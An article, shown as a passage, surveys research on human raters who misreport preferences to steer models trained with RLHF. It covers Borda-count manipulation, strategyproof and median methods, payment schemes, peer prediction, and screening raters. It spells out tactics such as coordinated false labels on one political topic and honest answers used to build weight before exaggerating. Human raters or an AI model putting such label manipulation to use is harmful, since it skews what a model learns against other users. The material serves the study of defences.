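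Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better, so raters cannot exaggerate by giving an extreme score. But the reward model is fitted so that more consistent choices count as a stronger preference. If a rater picks one kind of response over another 60% of the time, the fitted difference in score is 0.4, and at 95% it is 2.9. A rater with a mild preference can therefore exaggerate it by almost always choosing the kind they prefer.

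### The Borda count

A rater can also gain by lying about a response that has no chance of winning. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. To find a response's Borda count, take the share of raters who prefer it to each other response, then average those shares. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

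Suppose five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count if all are honest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Borda count if the two who prefer B say that C beats A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The two raters who prefer B actually like A better than C, but by reporting that they like C better than A, they give B the highest score. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have the same incentive. They did not test whether raters act on it.

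Raters who do this need not be malicious. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are wealthier and would slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot mentions the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it. A low-income student who foresaw this would have good reason to give every popular alternative a low rating, however useful it was.

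Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. This can reveal where labels conflict, but not whether the raters reported honestly.

### Training methods that remove the incentive

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a training method that makes honesty pay without money. They describe each rater's taste as a set of weights on features of a response, and add up the weighted features to get the response's value to that rater. A method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the others report,

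expected value of the final model after honest labels ≥ expected value after labels that follow any false set of weights

where the rater's true weights determine the value on both sides.

They show that two existing methods fail this test, even though both keep each rater's labels separate to balance different interests. In one example, one rater cares only about, say, detail, and another only about friendliness. Response A scores 0.50 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. The method picks the response with the higher total value.

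| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the rater who wants detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the rater who wants friendliness | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the rater who wants detail claims to dislike friendliness | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from A to B, which the liar prefers. A similar lie works against a method designed to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible.

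A single liar can do much more damage than this. In the worst case, a rater pretends to care intensely about a feature nobody values, because a response they slightly prefer has a lot of it. The method then picks that response, and the other raters lose almost everything for a tiny gain to the liar. This requires the pretended preference to outweigh everyone else's real preferences combined, so the example is a poor guide to how much damage is likely.

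Making manipulation impossible can also leave raters with a much worse result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must always decide. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise at nearly 1. The compromise is worth almost 10 in total, but a rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, which is worth only about 1 in total.

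#### The median method

Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature separately, for example by becoming friendlier without becoming less detailed. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels, with a margin of error, and takes each feature's median weight across raters. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

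If the estimates were perfect, honesty would always be best, for the same reason as with the ratings of 2, 5 and 8. Estimation errors let a rater gain something by lying. The most a rater can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour the model could learn, because a liar might push the model in any direction.

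The price is some loss of quality. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the requester doubles the number of raters, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the requester needs eight times as many labels in total.

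The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows. That happens when tastes are spread evenly around the mean, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose a fifth of students value information about the Pell Grant at 10 and the rest value it at −1. The mean is 1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many students there are, so the chatbot would leave the grant out and the bound would not hold.

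### When pooled labels are enough

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about ordinary training on pooled labels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, they prove that this training is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer, however slightly, and the model later faces the same mix of questions as in training. The model's overall effect on each rater is then the same as if it answered every question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice, so a rater who prefers B can't gain by voting for A.

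This is consistent with the Borda example, where the model always gave the top-scoring response. Suppose the model instead chose between two responses at a time, with probabilities based on their scores. The lie about C would raise the model's chance of choosing B over A from 40% to 58%. But the model would also start choosing C over A 22% of the time and C over B 18% of the time, and the liars would lose more from this than they gained. A developer who sets β high, so that the model nearly always gives the top-scoring response, loses this protection against lying.

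Following a random rater also ignores how strongly people feel. In theory, the resulting loss of value has no limit, because a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with much at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four sets of real human choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems. They used these choices to measure preferences and did not test whether anyone had lied.

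### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use money instead. They consider groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one fine-tuned model and report how much they value different responses. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the responses it likes least. Each group therefore pays for the loss its participation causes the others:

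payment = others' value if the provider had trained without the group − others' value under the actual model

The full formula also includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, but this example with the two raters who want detail and friendliness leaves it out. If the rater who wants detail is honest, the method picks A, as it would have without them, so they pay nothing and keep a value of 0.50. If they lie, the method picks B, which is worth 0.75 to them, but the other rater loses 0.50. The liar has to pay that 0.50 and is left with 0.25.

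In simulations with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its preferences or its size, but reporting honestly was always best once the payment was included.

This scheme is for customers, who benefit from the model and can pay for it. An employer could adapt it by paying raters a fixed wage and deducting the charges, since the wage doesn't depend on a rater's own report and so leaves the incentives unchanged. But calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for every participant, with that participant left out. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that take less computation, such as using versions of the model saved during training. The employer would also need to know how much money each rater would give up for a better model.

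Hao and Duan pay raters in influence. In each round, raters state the probability that one response is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of their answers. It then tests the model on customers, observes which responses they prefer, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The weight update uses the quadratic scoring rule, so raters keep the most weight on average by stating what they believe. Suppose α, which sets the speed of the updates, is 0.1, and a rater is 70% sure that customers will prefer the first response in each round. The rater loses an average of 2.1% of their weight per round by stating 70%, and 3% by exaggerating to 100%. After 50 rounds, an honest rater has about 1.6 times as much weight as one who exaggerates.

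The scheme relies on Hao and Duan's assumption that raters want as much weight as possible, whatever the model learns. That assumption also explains why the median fails in their analysis. Only the median answer counts, so raters who want theirs chosen all give the same number, whatever they think. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that raters care about the final model. Such a rater could build up weight by answering honestly on most topics, then use it to exaggerate on the one that matters to them. In the last round, exaggerating carries no penalty. The scheme also reduces the weight of honest raters whose tastes differ from the customers', so it is better suited to forecasting what customers will like than to reporting a rater's own impression.

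### Why peer prediction does not remove the motive

A peer-prediction payment deters a rater who cares about the model from lying only if the rater values the money lost by lying more than the influence gained. In the running example, with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and a point worth 54 cents, an honest rater earns an average of $43 from 1,000 comments. A rater who calls everything offensive earns nothing on average, so anyone willing to give up more than $43 to make the chatbot stricter will still lie. Making each point worth ten times as much would raise that figure to $432, but the requester would have to pay every honest rater $432 for reading time worth about $43.

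Lying about only some comments is much cheaper. Calling a harmless comment offensive costs a rater 5.4 cents on average, and calling an offensive one fine costs about 22 cents. If 20 of the 1,000 comments are about a certain politician and the rater sees nothing wrong with 16 of them, calling those 16 offensive costs the rater about 86 cents.

A single rater has little influence in a large crowd. Among 1,000 raters, someone who reports 10 instead of 8 raises the average by only 0.002. A coordinated group has more influence and may lose less pay by misreporting. If its members all call comments about a particular politician offensive, they agree with one another more often than chance predicts, and multi-task schemes reward that kind of agreement.

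### Evidence about real raters

These papers show that raters can have an incentive to steer a model, but none offers evidence that paid raters try to. Sun and colleagues simulated the groups, Hao and Duan generated their raters' preferences at random, and the other arguments rest on proofs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

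A dataset's labels can depend heavily on who supplies them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency tended to push the labels in a particular direction in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But inconsistency often comes from people who have no settled opinion, and is not a sign of deliberate steering. Raters who steer the labels deliberately may be unusually consistent, so this filter would tend to keep them.

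Screening raters before hiring them has a similar weakness. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. An applicant who wanted to influence the model on one narrow topic could pass by answering honestly about everything else.

A requester could test whether raters misreport to influence a model by randomly splitting them into two groups, using one group's labels to train a chatbot and the other's only for research, and telling each group how its labels will be used. The requester would need to compare the spread of the labels in each group as well as the averages, because raters with opposite views might exaggerate in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.
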